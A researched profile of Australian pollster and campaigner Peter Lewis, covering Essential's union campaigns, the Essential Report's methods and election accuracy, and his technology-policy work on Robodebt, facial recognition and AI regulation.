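# Peter Lewis: Career in Australian Polling, Political Campaigning and Technology Policy

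## From journalism to Essential Media

Peter Lewis is an Australian campaign strategist, pollster and columnist. He is executive director and co-owner of Essential, a company that runs political campaigns and conducts opinion research, and he oversees its national poll, the Essential Report. Since 2019 he has also worked on technology policy. That June he published *Webtopia*, a book about the failings of the internet, and in November he took charge of the Centre for Responsible Technology at the Australia Institute, a think tank. In late 2023 he and Per Capita, another think tank, launched the Centre of the Public Square, which aims to improve public debate.

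Lewis's career matters to Australian debate on technology and AI because he both measures public opinion and tries to change it. He polls Australians, interprets the results in a column for Guardian Australia and argues for particular technology policies. His company works for trade unions and has worked for the party now in government.

### Parties, unions and think tanks

Two groups dominate Australian federal politics. The centre-left Australian Labor Party grew out of the trade unions in the 1890s. Unions still affiliate to it, give it money and supply many of its politicians. The Coalition is a standing alliance of the Liberal Party, which is conservative despite its name, and the mainly rural National Party. The Coalition governed under John Howard from 1996 to 2007. Labor returned to office in May 2022 under Anthony Albanese and won again in May 2025.

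The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) represents the union movement nationally, and each state has its own body. In New South Wales, this was the Labor Council, later renamed Unions NSW. Think tanks work outside the parties, publishing policy proposals, making submissions to official inquiries and providing commentators to the media. Most have a recognisable political leaning. The Australia Institute and Per Capita are on the left, and the Institute of Public Affairs is on the right.

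### Newspapers, a minister's office and Workers Online

Lewis worked as a journalist on *The Daily Telegraph*, a Sydney tabloid, and then as a ministerial adviser, according to his speaker biography for WOMADelaide, an Adelaide festival. Trinca's newspaper report *Workers Online* (1999) records that he was press secretary to Jeff Shaw, the New South Wales industrial relations minister. He had left both jobs by February 1999, when the Labor Council made him editor of a new weekly internet newspaper, also called *Workers Online*.

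Trinca wrote long before Lewis was known for polling, and her article does not mention Essential. The evidence that she was writing about the same Peter Lewis is the match between the two careers and what he wrote next. *Peter Lewis*, an author page on the website of the Australian journal On Line Opinion, introduces him as the director of Essential and lists articles from 2002 onwards on unions and the Labor Party, including one on what the Labor Council had done well.

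The Labor Council thought that the mainstream press ignored or distorted the union side of the news, and wanted to bypass it. Green Left's *NSW Labor Council launches 'Workers Online'* (1999) reported that about 20% of Australian workers had internet access at home, so the council also asked union delegates to print copies and hand them out. Lewis told Trinca that he wanted a "tabloid, in-your-face" style. He planned a sports column, interviews with questions sent in by readers, and a regular column on the opinions of Piers Akerman, a *Daily Telegraph* columnist hostile to unions. He hoped to build a subscriber list large enough to sell advertising and cover the paper's costs.

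By June 2001 *Workers Online* was reaching more than 5,000 unionists a week. In *Censorship in the labour movement*, Sjoberg (2001) complained that the paper had refused her letter criticising the head of the state's police union. Its written policy protected affiliated unions from attack and allowed only affiliates to criticise Labor governments. Sjoberg belonged to a rival socialist party and had her own quarrel with Labor, but she quoted the policy directly. She did not name Lewis. The refusal came from Paul Howes, a Labor Council employee who later led the Australian Workers' Union and became a client of Essential.

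### Who founded Essential, and who owns it

Tony Douglas founded Essential Media Communications in 1997, according to the company, and the Australian Education Union was its first client. The WOMADelaide biography describes Lewis as "establishing his own consultancy". If this means Essential, it cannot be right, because Lewis was at the Labor Council in 1999. The same biography dates *Webtopia* a year too early.

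Lewis was at Essential by 4 June 2010, when he signed *Political Ads are All About Turnaround* as a director. He may well have arrived some years earlier, since On Line Opinion, which published him from 2002 to 2008, identifies him by that job. He now owns the company with Peter Stahel, whom Essential promoted to managing director in mid-2020. As executive director, Lewis has the more public role, which includes the poll and the column.

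Stahel came from a different part of the left. The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Lobbyist Details*, an entry in the Australian Capital Territory's lobbyist register, shows that he advised three Greens senators, Kerry Nettle, Bob Brown and Christine Milne, over a period ending in June 2015. The Greens compete with Labor for left-wing votes, and Lewis had warned unions against them in a November 2002 article whose title compared the party's appeal to a siren song. Essential later made the Greens' national advertising for the 2010 federal election.

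### Your Rights at Work

A campaign consultancy finds out how voters understand an issue, chooses the words and images most likely to persuade them, and makes the advertisements and websites. Essential's best-known campaign work was for the unions before the 2007 federal election.

In October 2004 the Coalition won re-election and, unexpectedly, control of the Senate, the upper house that had blocked or amended Howard's earlier labour laws. His government then introduced Work Choices, which cut protected working conditions from seventeen to five and restricted what unions could do (Muir 2010, *'Your Rights at Work' campaign*). The ACTU responded with a campaign planned to last until the next election, paid for by a levy of A$5.50 a year on each union member.

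The ACTU and the Australian Manufacturing Workers' Union hired Essential in 2005 to develop the campaign's communications strategy. Tony Douglas told Vermeesch (2008) that Essential began with focus groups of workers on average incomes. People earning under A$60,000 a year did not think of themselves as middle class, a term they reserved for doctors and lawyers. They called themselves working people or working families, while Labor's leaders were talking about "middle Australia".

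The focus groups also settled an argument about the message. Many in the unions expected to campaign on fairness, but participants disagreed about what was fair. Rights were more concrete because the law already gave people certain protections that the government proposed to remove. The slogan became "Your Rights at Work: Worth Fighting For", and in the year before the election "Voting" replaced "Fighting".

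Essential then made eight television commercials. The first showed a working mother facing dismissal over a late change to her roster. Vermeesch dates the start of the advertising to 2006, but Muir's date of June 2005 is more likely because she reports that the government rushed out its own advertisements the following month, before it had drafted the law. In the second phase the commercials attacked particular parts of the legislation, above all the individual contracts that could replace collective agreements. Later ones targeted narrower groups, such as grandparents worried about the next generation, and in 2007 the campaign tied the laws to the interests of big business.

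Polling before and after the first two commercials showed that awareness of the laws rose from about 35% to 77%, and opposition from 38% to 64%. Rallies, government advertising and heavy news coverage occurred in the same period, so the commercials' effect cannot be separated from theirs.

The election result raises the same difficulty. Unions targeted 24 Coalition seats and Labor won 20 of them. The average swing in those 20 seats was 7.26 points, compared with 5.44 nationally, but this leaves out the four seats Labor did not win. Many of the 20 were in Queensland, where the swing was large across the state. Comparing each seat with Vermeesch's average for its state reduces the advantage from 1.8 points to about 1.4. The campaign may also have shifted votes nationally, which a comparison between seats would miss.

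The unions did most of the work themselves. They set up nearly a hundred local groups, put paid organisers into more than twenty marginal seats and held national days of protest, which they broadcast by satellite to clubs and hotels. Sally McManus, a union branch secretary throughout the campaign, described it in *The 'Your Rights At Work' Campaign* (McManus 2009). She wrote that the words "worth fighting for" came from focus groups, and recalled that many officials were offended by the idea of paying outsiders to tell them what their members thought. She also warned that after any victory, people with an interest in one part of the campaign will call that part decisive. She gave the example of media companies claiming that television advertising had won. She thought the unions had won the argument by the middle of 2006 through the slow work of talking to people in workplaces and towns.

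Essential shaped the campaign's message and made the commercials, while the ACTU decided the strategy, raised the money and directed the organising. In Essential Media's *Buckets of Gold and Fifty Paces* (2010), Lewis claimed a larger role for the company than the evidence supports, writing that it had been "behind the wheel" of the campaign. He wrote as someone who had worked on the campaign, but the detailed accounts of Essential's part are by Douglas and don't identify a particular role for Lewis.

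He concluded from it that a campaign should tell its story before its opponent does and describe the issue so that everyone feels affected. He also thought that ordinary people are the most believable messengers, that facts can illustrate an experience but don't win an argument alone, and that every case study must stand up to checking. He applied these lessons to the mining companies that were then advertising against a new tax on their profits. They reportedly had A$100 million to spend in three months, about four times what the unions had spent in three years. He thought they might be wasting their money, since glossy advertisements reminded voters how much the companies could afford to pay.

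Lewis was hardly neutral. Five days earlier he had described how Essential took 48 hours to write and produce a 30-second commercial for the Australian Workers' Union that used the mining magnate Clive Palmer to attack the mining lobby. The forecast also turned out badly. Later that month Labor replaced its prime minister, Kevin Rudd, and his successor, Julia Gillard, soon negotiated a smaller tax with the largest miners.

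### Every Australian Counts

The second case, Every Australian Counts, was a less partisan campaign for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), under which government pays for the support each person with a significant and permanent disability needs. The NDIS Review, a government inquiry into the scheme, dates the campaign to 2010, when people with disability, families, carers and service providers joined forces, and credits it with winning over the public and politicians. In 2011 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, found existing disability services underfunded and unfair and recommended an insurance scheme. According to Every Australian Counts, the campaign officially launched that year and the NDIS began in a few places in July 2013.

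Essential handled the digital side of the campaign, and lists the online strategy, website, videos and other materials as its work. The National Disability and Carer Alliance, a coalition formed in 2009, ran the campaign. According to Every Australian Counts' *Journey so far*, the alliance hired John Della Bosca, a former New South Wales disability minister, and a team of state organisers. The NDIS Review puts the number of people who supported the campaign at more than 200,000.

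In its biography of Lewis, the Australia Institute says that as a principal of Essential he was "behind" Every Australian Counts and Never Alone, a campaign against family violence for the Luke Batty Foundation. That wording is generous about his role in Every Australian Counts. Della Bosca and the Alliance led the campaign, and Lewis helped to lead a firm that supplied it with an important service.

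### Clients, lobbying and work for Labor

Both campaigns came from the part of Australian politics where Essential finds most of its business. On Line Opinion describes the company as working for unions, environmental groups and other "progressive" organisations. In 2012 Essential Media said its partners included the manufacturing, transport and media unions, several bodies from the not-for-profit superannuation (retirement savings) industry, and Science and Technology Australia, which represents scientists. It also won an ACTU award for "Keep Our Cops", an online campaign for the NSW Police Association, the union that Sjoberg had tried to criticise in *Workers Online*.

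Essential Research continued to work for unions. Its *ACTU 2310 REP Marginal electorate survey* (2023), conducted for the ACTU, asked voters which groups had too much power, and 64% said large businesses while 30% said unions. Such research can guide a client's strategy and give it a figure to publish.

Essential is also a registered lobbyist, so it may approach politicians and officials on behalf of paying clients. Its entry in the Australian Capital Territory register lists Lewis and Stahel as directors, and Stahel and Anthony James Douglas as the people authorised to lobby. That entry lists no clients, and neither does the Victorian Government's *Essential Media Communications*, the equivalent entry in Victoria. These registers cover only lobbying, so a union that buys a poll or a commercial from Essential would not appear on them.

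Essential was part of the research team for Labor's winning campaign at the 2022 federal election, but whether it also worked for Labor in 2025 is unconfirmed. *Dutton's Sliding Doors*, an Institute of Public Affairs analysis of the 2025 election, identifies a different firm, Redbridge, as Labor's own pollster, and mentions Essential only as a "trade union-backed" publisher of polls. A party can hire more than one research company, so Essential may still have worked for Labor in that campaign.

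## The Essential Report and the columns built on it

Essential launched the Essential Report in 2004. The poll covers how Australians would vote and what they think of the party leaders and issues in the news. Lewis wrote about the results for several outlets before Guardian Australia.

### From Crikey to the Guardian

By 2010 the poll was weekly and free to the media. Lewis (2010), in *Polling to the People*, explained how the company could afford this. A research firm called Your Source had a panel of more than 70,000 people who answered surveys in return for credit at Myer, a department store. Every week it ran an omnibus, a single survey with questions for several clients, and Essential added a few political questions. Neither company made money directly from the poll, but both used the results to advertise their online polling.

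Essential's researchers chose the questions on Fridays, with help from Vic Fingerhut, a polling consultant in Washington. The answers came back ten days later. Essential distributed them through the online publication Crikey, and Lewis discussed them on Sky News and wrote them up for The Punch, an opinion website.

Guardian Australia began publishing Essential's poll in February 2017, according to Mediaweek's *Guardian Australia to publish weekly political poll* (2017). In their announcement, which appears in Mumbrella's *The Guardian partners with Essential to create new report*, the partners promised results 48 weeks a year and jointly developed topical questions. They also described the report as Australia's first weekly poll, although Essential had been polling weekly for at least seven years.

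Essential polled every week and published a two-week rolling average until January 2018, when Bowe (2018), in *Essential Research*, reported that it would move to polling every fortnight. Essential Research's *The Essential Report* (2019) still has "weekly" near the front, but "fortnightly" in the appendix. Essential Research's *The Essential Report* (2020) uses only "fortnightly". The company polls more often when politics is busy, as it did during the 2019 election campaign.

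### How Essential makes a poll

The survey company Qualtrics now recruits the respondents from online panels whose members answer surveys for rewards. According to Essential Research's *Methodology Disclosure Statement*, each survey opens on Wednesday night, closes on Sunday and usually collects more than 1,000 responses. Essential sets quotas for age, gender and location so that the sample roughly resembles the adult population.

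The Essential Report asks its voting questions first, before any topical question that might influence the answers. The 2021 questionnaire in Essential Research's *Essential Report Omnibus Poll* asks which party respondents would give their first-preference vote if a federal election "was held tomorrow". Anyone who doesn't know is then asked which party they are leaning towards.

Australians rank the candidates on their ballot papers. When a candidate is eliminated from the count, each of their votes passes to the voter's next choice. The two-party-preferred vote is the split between Labor and the Coalition after this process. To estimate it, Essential asks supporters of other parties which of the two they would rank higher. If they can't say, Essential assumes they will divide as similar voters did at past elections.

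The rest of the survey covers leaders and topical issues. Essential's staff write new questions each fortnight and repeat some old ones to track changes.

Quotas never produce an exact match with the population, so Essential weights the answers. If the sample has too few young men, each young man's answer counts for a little more. The main technique, RIM weighting, adjusts the sample for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until all the totals match their targets. The targets come from the Australian Bureau of Statistics and the Australian Electoral Commission. Guardian Australia then reports the results, and Essential posts the tables and question wording on its website.

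Weighting makes a poll less precise, because the result leans more heavily on some respondents than on others. The effective sample size measures this loss. The standard formula, where w is the weight of each respondent, is:

effective sample size = (sum of all w)² ÷ (sum of all w²)

If all the weights are equal, this is simply the number of interviews. The more they vary, the smaller it becomes.

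Essential Research's *The Essential Report* (2021), a set of questions about Facebook for Monash University, gives the figures for a typical survey. Essential interviewed 1,094 people between 22 and 26 September 2021. After weighting, their answers were worth 1,024 equally weighted interviews, or 94% of the actual number. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ effective sample size)

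Here p is the share of people giving a particular answer. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters quote that case:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,024) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

With equal weights, the 1,094 interviews would have given a margin of 3.0 points, so weighting increased the margin very little. The margin is much wider for small groups. For the 89 South Australians in the survey, it is more than 10 points even before weighting.

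The loss of effective sample size from weighting has since grown. A later edition of Essential Research's *Essential Report Omnibus Poll* covers every survey from May 2021 to February 2025. In the last survey, 1,146 interviews had an effective sample size of 898, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Essential had by then added education and past vote to its weights, which probably explains most of the drop.

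All these margins assume a random sample, which an online panel is not. Essential acknowledged this in its 2019 and 2020 reports, which also listed question wording and weighting as possible sources of error. *The polls*, Goot's chapter on the 2025 election, makes the same objection to the whole industry, that pollsters fill quotas from panels that were unrepresentative to begin with.

### Keeping undecided voters in

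Until 2019 Essential, like other pollsters, excluded undecided voters from its two-party figures, so Labor and the Coalition added up to 100%. It published no voting figures for more than a year after the 2019 election. It resumed in July 2020 with a new measure, "2PP+", that included undecided voters. The first result was Labor 47%, Coalition 45% and undecided 8%.

With undecided voters excluded, Labor's share was 47 ÷ (47 + 45), or 51.1%, which another pollster would have published as a 51–49 lead. Essential's figures for the same responses include undecided voters and show both sides below 50%.

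Lewis gave his reasons in Australian Associated Press' *Undecided voters given a voice in politics*. He said that leaving out undecided voters would "disenfranchise the disengaged", and that voters who decide late largely determine elections. In his last poll before the 2019 election, 7% were undecided. He also disliked news reports that treated a two-point movement as important when it was within the margin of error. Essential would therefore publish voting figures only once a quarter, several polls at a time.

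The quarterly schedule lasted about 18 months. In February 2022, three months before the next election, Essential went back to publishing voting figures every fortnight, as The Poll Bludger's *Essential Research 2PP+* (2022) reported.

The election analyst Kevin Bonham liked the new measure's reminder that a narrow lead is not a certain win, but he rejected most of the case for it. Bonham (2020), in *Essential's New 2PP Plus*, argued that undecided voters had not caused the 2019 polling error. The Coalition normally does better among early voters than among election-day voters. A late swing to the Coalition should have narrowed that gap, but it grew slightly. He also thought the measure counted the wrong people as undecided. Someone torn between the Coalition and One Nation, a right-wing populist party, may be certain to rank the Coalition above Labor, which settles their two-party vote,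 yet Essential would class that vote as undecided.

Bonham's argument about 2019 is stronger than Lewis's, but Lewis's broader point still holds because a reader who sees "47–45, with 8% undecided" is less likely to think the result is settled.

### The record at three elections

Polls can be checked against actual votes only at elections. In January 2019 Essential told its readers that a pollster's record was the best guide to its accuracy, and noted that its final two-party figure in 2016 had been wrong by only 0.1 points. None of its final polls since then has been as close. The table compares Labor's two-party-preferred vote in each final poll, excluding undecided voters, with the election result.

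| Election | Interviews | Final poll | Result | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,201 | 51.5% | 48.5% | +3.0 |
| 2022 | 1,599 | 51% | 52.1% | −1.1 |
| 2025 | 2,163 | 52.1% | 55.2% | −3.1 |

Essential and every other national pollster picked the wrong winner of the 2019 federal election. Essential's final figures, in The Conversation's *Final poll wrap*, had the Coalition on 38.5% of first preferences and Labor on 36.2%. The official results in Muller's *The 2019 federal election* (2020) work out at 41.4% and 33.3%. Essential therefore underestimated the Coalition and overestimated Labor by almost three points each, and its method of distributing preferences made hardly any difference. An industry inquiry blamed unrepresentative samples, according to Research Live's *‘Unrepresentative’ samples led to Australian polling ‘failure’, finds inquiry* (2020).

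The 2022 poll looks much better on the two-party vote. In a comparison of the polls, Resolve Strategic, a rival pollster, put Essential's final figure at 51–49 to Labor, about a point from the result. Essential did worse on first preferences. Bonham (2022), in *Federal Election 2022*, called its result "not great", because its Labor vote was too high even if no undecided voters went on to choose Labor. Throughout the campaign, Essential had also put the major parties too high and independents too low. After an earlier election at which it did well, Essential Media had itself argued that first preferences are the fairer test of a poll. Two-party figures depend partly on assumptions about preferences, and errors can cancel out.

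In its *Essential Report Post-Election Methodology Review*, Essential Research reported that both major parties had won fewer first preferences at the 2022 election than its poll suggested, while independents had won more. It found no fault with the demographic make-up of its samples and blamed its weighting by party identification.

At the end of each survey, Essential asked people which party they generally felt closest to, whatever their current voting intention. It then weighted the sample to a target for each party, on the assumption that such loyalties change slowly. But Australians were becoming less attached to parties, and 2022 was a breakthrough year for independents, so the old targets gave too much weight to major-party loyalists. Bonham thought this weighting probably also explained why Essential's numbers had barely moved during the campaign, even when other polls were turning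 sharply against the Coalition. He gave Essential some credit for being different, because its figures cast doubt on the landslide that several other polls implied.

Essential replaced party identification with past vote, asking people how they had voted in 2022 and weighting the answers to match the official result. That result is at least a real count, although the method relies on people remembering and reporting their vote correctly. The company also updated its population targets to the 2021 census. It said it would not know whether the changes had worked until the 2025 election.

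They worked in part. Essential's final 2025 poll gave Labor and the Coalition a combined 66% of first preferences, and they won 66.4%, so it no longer overstated their combined vote as earlier polls had. But it still understated the vote for independents and other small parties by four points and overstated One Nation's by nearly four. It also put the Coalition ahead of Labor, 34% to 32%, when Labor won 34.6% and the Coalition 31.8%.

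Goot compared ten national polls from the last days of that campaign, and all ten underestimated Labor. Essential's average error on first preferences was 2.6 points, the third largest. On the two-party vote it came seventh. Essential had finished interviewing six days before the election, earlier than any other poll, but Goot did not think a late swing explained the industry's errors. He suspected that people who answer polls differ from those who don't in ways that weighting cannot correct. He also raised the possibility of herding, in which pollsters adjust their figures to stay close to their rivals'.

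### Turning numbers into columns

Lewis wrote regular columns about the poll long before the Guardian partnership. In 2010 they appeared on The Drum, the opinion site of Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC. Essential Media (2010) posted the openings of six columns from October and November on its own website. Most begin with a scene or a joke, and several then cite that week's poll and offer Labor advice.

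In one column, Lewis writes that anyone trying to rescue Labor should start at the kitchen table, where families go through the bills, and he cites that week's Essential Report as evidence that the party is in trouble. In another, he compares Joe Hockey, the Coalition's treasury spokesman, to a schoolboy who thinks he has discovered a new fad, for taking up bank regulation. He uses the poll to argue that there are "votes to be won" in the idea, and warns that others may soon take it up more seriously than Hockey. The columns follow the advice he had given campaigners earlier that year, to use figures to illustrate a story.

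Lewis writes as a participant on the left, and gives readers an experienced campaigner's view of what poll results mean for strategy. In the column on immigration detention, he urges progressives to energetically support Labor's decision to move women and children out of the detention centres, and complains that the left has been behaving like "jilted lovers" since the election. In another, he argues that Labor's handling of the war in Afghanistan is exposing it to attack from its left.

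The weak step is usually the inference from opinion to votes. A poll can show that most people want tighter rules for banks without showing that any of them would change their vote over it. Lewis made this point himself in 2020, when more than two-thirds of respondents approved of how governments were handling the pandemic. He told Australian Associated Press that people were cheering for the government, but that it "hasn't really changed voting intention".

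### A pollster with clients

Lewis's company chooses the poll questions, and in his columns he tells readers what politicians should do about the answers. The company also works for unions and campaign groups, and did research for Labor's 2022 campaign. A pollster in that position could favour a client through the choice of topics, the wording of a question or the finding that leads a column, without altering any figures.

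Essential's errors at elections show no consistent lean towards either side. It overstated Labor's two-party vote in 2019, as did every other pollster, and understated it in 2022 and 2025. But elections test only the voting figures. Findings about bank regulation or public service jobs can't be checked against an official count, and Lewis's clients are most likely to care about those findings.

The wording of Essential's questionnaire from February 2025, less than three months before the election, could easily have affected answers about public service cuts and the Labor government's record. Essential told respondents that the Coalition planned to cut the public service but had not given a number, and had criticised Labor for adding 36,000 workers. It then asked whether they supported cuts "on this scale", although the Coalition had not announced a scale. Later it showed them eight "achievements"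 of the Labor government and asked which they had heard of, then how important each one was, but included no matching list of failures. Other questions were more balanced. Of four statements about the effects of the job cuts, two were favourable to the Coalition's plan. The voting and leadership questions came earlier in the survey, so the wording could not have affected those answers.

Lewis and Essential can reasonably reply that they work in the open. The byline on his Guardian column discloses his position at Essential and the company's research for Labor. Essential also publishes its questions, so readers who dislike the wording about job cuts can discount the result. It belongs to the Australian Polling Council, which pollsters formed after the 2019 failure and whose members commit to disclosing their methods whenever they intentionally publish a poll (Bonham 2019). Most pollsters active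 in 2025 had not joined, and Goot notes that nobody audits Australian polls. By local standards, Essential is one of the more transparent companies.

The council's disclosure rules cover how a pollster conducts a survey, but not how a columnist interprets it. Readers cannot tell from a note about Labor whether a union with a stake in that week's topic is also a client. Essential's 2021 disclosure form also mentions "client proprietary content" in the same survey as the published questions, so paying clients can put private questions to the same respondents. Readers cannot know what those questions were or whether they came before published questions on the same subject.

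## The Centre for Responsible Technology, 2019 to 2023

*Webtopia* came out in June 2019, twenty years after Lewis became editor of *Workers Online*. It describes his generation's life before the web, the future they expected from it, the disappointing present and what might still be possible. The publisher, NewSouth, summarises his conclusion as "technology itself is not the problem. We are." Lewis drew on conversations with entrepreneurs, politicians, pastors, parents, teachers and journalists.

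Lewis's early hopes for the web were extravagant. *The tech god that failed*, Kelly's (2019) review for the magazine Inside Story, quotes Lewis recalling that he had expected a rejuvenated United Nations, African and Middle Eastern countries that skipped the industrial economy, and the end of the nation-state. His remedies were more modest, as he wanted governments to regulate the companies that control the internet and individuals to use it safely and ethically.

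Kelly thought these remedies amounted to very little, and pointed out that Lewis was asking individuals to take responsibility for something they had little power over. He also complained that Lewis believed what his interviewees told him about themselves. His main example was the editor of Guardian Australia, where Lewis was a columnist, who described her site's model as the opposite of clickbait. The review is hostile and much of it is about Lewis's prose, but the objection about individual responsibility is a good one. Lewis's later work put far more weight on regulation.

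His biography for the International Institute of Communications, a policy forum, credits him with five books. It names only *Webtopia* and *The Public Square Project*, a collection he edited with Jordan Guiao in 2021.

### A centre inside a think tank

The Australia Institute launched the Centre for Responsible Technology on 20 November 2019 at a bar at the Australian National University in Canberra. Lewis hosted the evening with Pia Andrews, a specialist in digital government, and Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar. The Australia Institute's podcast *The People vs Tech* (2019) is a recording of the event.

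The centre began with four policy areas: helping parents to raise "healthy digital kids", responsible use of data by organisations, the effect of AI on Australian jobs, and rebuilding the public square. Lewis would run the research while continuing at Essential. In The Australia Institute's *Australia Institute Launches New Responsible Tech Initiative*, he criticised the "unconstrained and unregulated march of digital disruption", and said there had been no central place to debate it away from the commercial interests that profited from it. In the five months since *Webtopia*, his focus had shifted markedly from users to companies.

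The Centre for Responsible Technology was independent of technology companies but still had ties to other interests. The Australia Institute is funded by donations, grants and commissioned research, and its clients include businesses and unions, according to the Centre's website. Essential also worked for unions, which had a stake in research on AI and jobs.

Guiao was a founding member of the centre's team and wrote much of its best-known work. He had been a digital strategist at the ABC and head of social media at SBS, Australia's other public broadcaster. By October 2023, his SXSW Sydney conference biography, *Jordan Guiao*, described him as the centre's director. The Australia Institute now lists the centre as defunct, and Lewis took the idea of the public square to Per Capita.

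The centre soon spent most of its time on the public square. The Australia Institute's research list, *Digital Technology & the Internet*, includes papers on disinformation, Google's economic claims and competition between social networks. One study published by the centre examined more than 69,000 tweets from two low points in Australia's relations with China for signs of a Chinese government campaign to influence Australian debate. It found no evidence of a major one.

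### Robodebt

The centre's first big argument about AI concerned Robodebt, an automated scheme that the federal government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. The system compared a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, with the income they had declared to Centrelink, the welfare agency, while receiving benefits. Legal researchers at the Australian National University told a parliamentary inquiry that it was lawful to use such a comparison as a reason to investigate. The government went wrong by dividing the year's income by 26 and assuming that the person had earned that average every fortnight.

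Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and lived on benefits for the other half:

annual income = 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000

averaged income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The system would conclude that this person had concealed A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, when they had earned nothing and said so. The department could have asked employers or banks for the real figures, as Dunlop notes in *Robodebt was both a crime and a preventable disaster*, but it didn't. In the weeks before Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The letters did not explain the basis of the debt, which the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) identified as a reason people found them so hard to challenge. The government eventually conceded in the Amato court case that it could not lawfully raise debts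 this way.

The centre's submission, *I, Robodebt*, dates from March 2020. It responded to a discussion paper on technology by the Australian Human Rights Commission, an official body that advises government but cannot make law. According to The Australia Institute's *Stronger Controls Around Artificial Intelligence Needed*, the centre wanted legal regulation instead of voluntary ethical codes, and asked for three things:

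- a process to ensure that AI does not discriminate by gender, race or class
- a "Technology Impact Statement" before anyone launches a new AI system
- a named human who authorises each automated decision and is responsible for it

Lewis said that these rules could have prevented Robodebt, because proper scrutiny would have shown that it targeted vulnerable people and gave them no clear way to seek redress. He compared AI to cars and medicines, which companies must show are safe before selling them.

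Anton van den Hengel, a professor of machine learning, objected to blaming the technology. In a press release from the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (2023), he argued that computer programs carry out people's instructions, and that the human motive behind the automation is to blame. He had a point, since Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand. But his argument supports Lewis's third demand. If people are to blame for what a program does, it makes sense to record who approved it, so that officials cannot blame the program instead.

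The impact statement is the weaker safeguard. Lizzie O'Shea, a lawyer who chairs the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, said at a webinar in 2021 that officials launched Robodebt knowing the number of notices would rise tenfold. A statement would have recorded the danger, but someone would still have needed the will and the power to stop the scheme.

The government had abandoned income averaging before the centre made its submission, and a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Lewis had no visible influence on either the decision or the inquiry. Reform of automated decisions was slow, and the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting on it in January 2025, when it received the Human Technology Institute's *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (2025). In its own submission on government automation, the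 Australian Human Rights Commission recommended an independent AI commissioner, similar to a post it had proposed in 2021.

### "The Danes of AI"

The Human Rights Commission's final report reached Parliament in May 2021. The next day, Lewis discussed it with O'Shea and Ed Santow, the commissioner responsible, in a webinar for the Australia Institute. The report recommended that human rights assessments take place before governments deploy a system, and that humans be accountable for government decisions. Both recommendations were close to what the centre had asked for.

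Santow told Lewis and O'Shea that experts like them had helped the commission frame its recommendations. This is the best evidence that the centre influenced anyone in an official position, although he was being polite to his hosts. The commission also consulted widely, and it had set out its general direction in the discussion paper before the centre responded. Santow already knew Lewis's work, having written an endorsement for *Webtopia*.

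Lewis himself made a commercial argument for regulation. In The Australia Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the transcript of the event, he suggests that Australia could export ethical and fair technology as an alternative to American "hyper-capitalist" products and Chinese state surveillance. He wanted Australians to become "the Danes of AI", known for this technology the way the Danes are known for furniture. He also complained that responsibility for technology was split among the attorney-general, the treasurer, the communications minister and several others, so nobody in government had an overall view.

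Lewis offered no evidence that foreign buyers would pay more for ethical AI, though the pitch is attractive. O'Shea pointed out that companies that do more than the rules require can lose out to competitors that don't, which was why she wanted rules for the whole market. This counts against Lewis's pitch, because Australian law can set such rules at home but not in the countries where he hoped to sell.

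Lewis put to Santow the industry's main objection, that innovators need to release things, see what fails and improve them. Santow replied that this was fine for a computer game but reckless for a medicine or a car. He would therefore regulate AI according to its use, with strict testing for bank loans or welfare decisions and very little for games. This approach is more workable than the centre's 2020 demand for an impact statement before any new AI system, because that demand would have covered trivial uses as well as dangerous ones.

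Lewis also mentioned polling that had found widespread support for parts of the commission's plan, and asked how to turn that support into action. O'Shea thought that many people would support the recommendations but that they assumed such protections already existed, and support of that kind puts little pressure on a government.

### Facial recognition

The commission's most contentious proposal was a moratorium on facial recognition in high-risk settings such as policing. Santow was worried about "one-to-many" systems, which try to pick a person out of a crowd or a large database, not about unlocking a phone, where software compares one face with one stored image. He said one-to-many systems were far less accurate than people with normal sight, and made more mistakes with women, people with darker skin and people with physical disabilities. He said even a perfectly accurate system would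 worry him, because widespread use would bring Australia closer to a surveillance state.

The centre had backed a moratorium since its 2020 submission. A complete ban would rule out some uses that may be worth the risk, and Santow accepted that targeted and proportionate uses could be justified case by case. He was alarmed by a bill that would let governments and some companies search a huge pool of official face images. A parliamentary committee had rejected the bill, which had already been stalled for years.

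By September 2021, South Australia, New South Wales and Victoria were testing apps that used facial recognition to check whether people were obeying home quarantine during the pandemic, and Western Australia was already using one. The centre asked for strict limits. In 2022, after it emerged that the retailers Bunnings, Kmart and The Good Guys were using facial recognition on customers, Lewis demanded an immediate moratorium. In a statement on the Centre for Responsible Technology's news page, he called on the government to carry out the commission's recommendation of the previous year, but the government did not impose a moratorium.

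### Safe and responsible AI

In June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the federal government opened a consultation on "safe and responsible AI". Guiao, not Lewis, wrote the centre's response, *No 'Responsible AI' without transparency and accountability* (2023), which concentrated on the companies that make AI models. He wanted them to disclose their training data and its sources, and to compensate the writers, artists, programmers and others whose work they used. He asked the government to bring AI explicitly under the Privacy Act, and to require companies to collect as little personal data as possible and use it only for the purpose people had agreed to.

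Of the other two recommendations, one was for independent oversight of AI research funded by technology companies. Guiao gave the example of the National AI Centre, which was part of an A$1 billion Google investment program. Lewis had made a similar complaint when Google announced the money, saying there were "always strings attached". The other was for a register of AI risks, followed by a moratorium on the most harmful uses. Guiao's examples included political manipulation with deepfakes, social scoring and automated weapons.

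He dismissed predictions that AI would end life on Earth or end scarcity as "little more than hype", but gave no argument for either judgement. The submission also left out two of the centre's best ideas from 2020, the impact statement and the named human.

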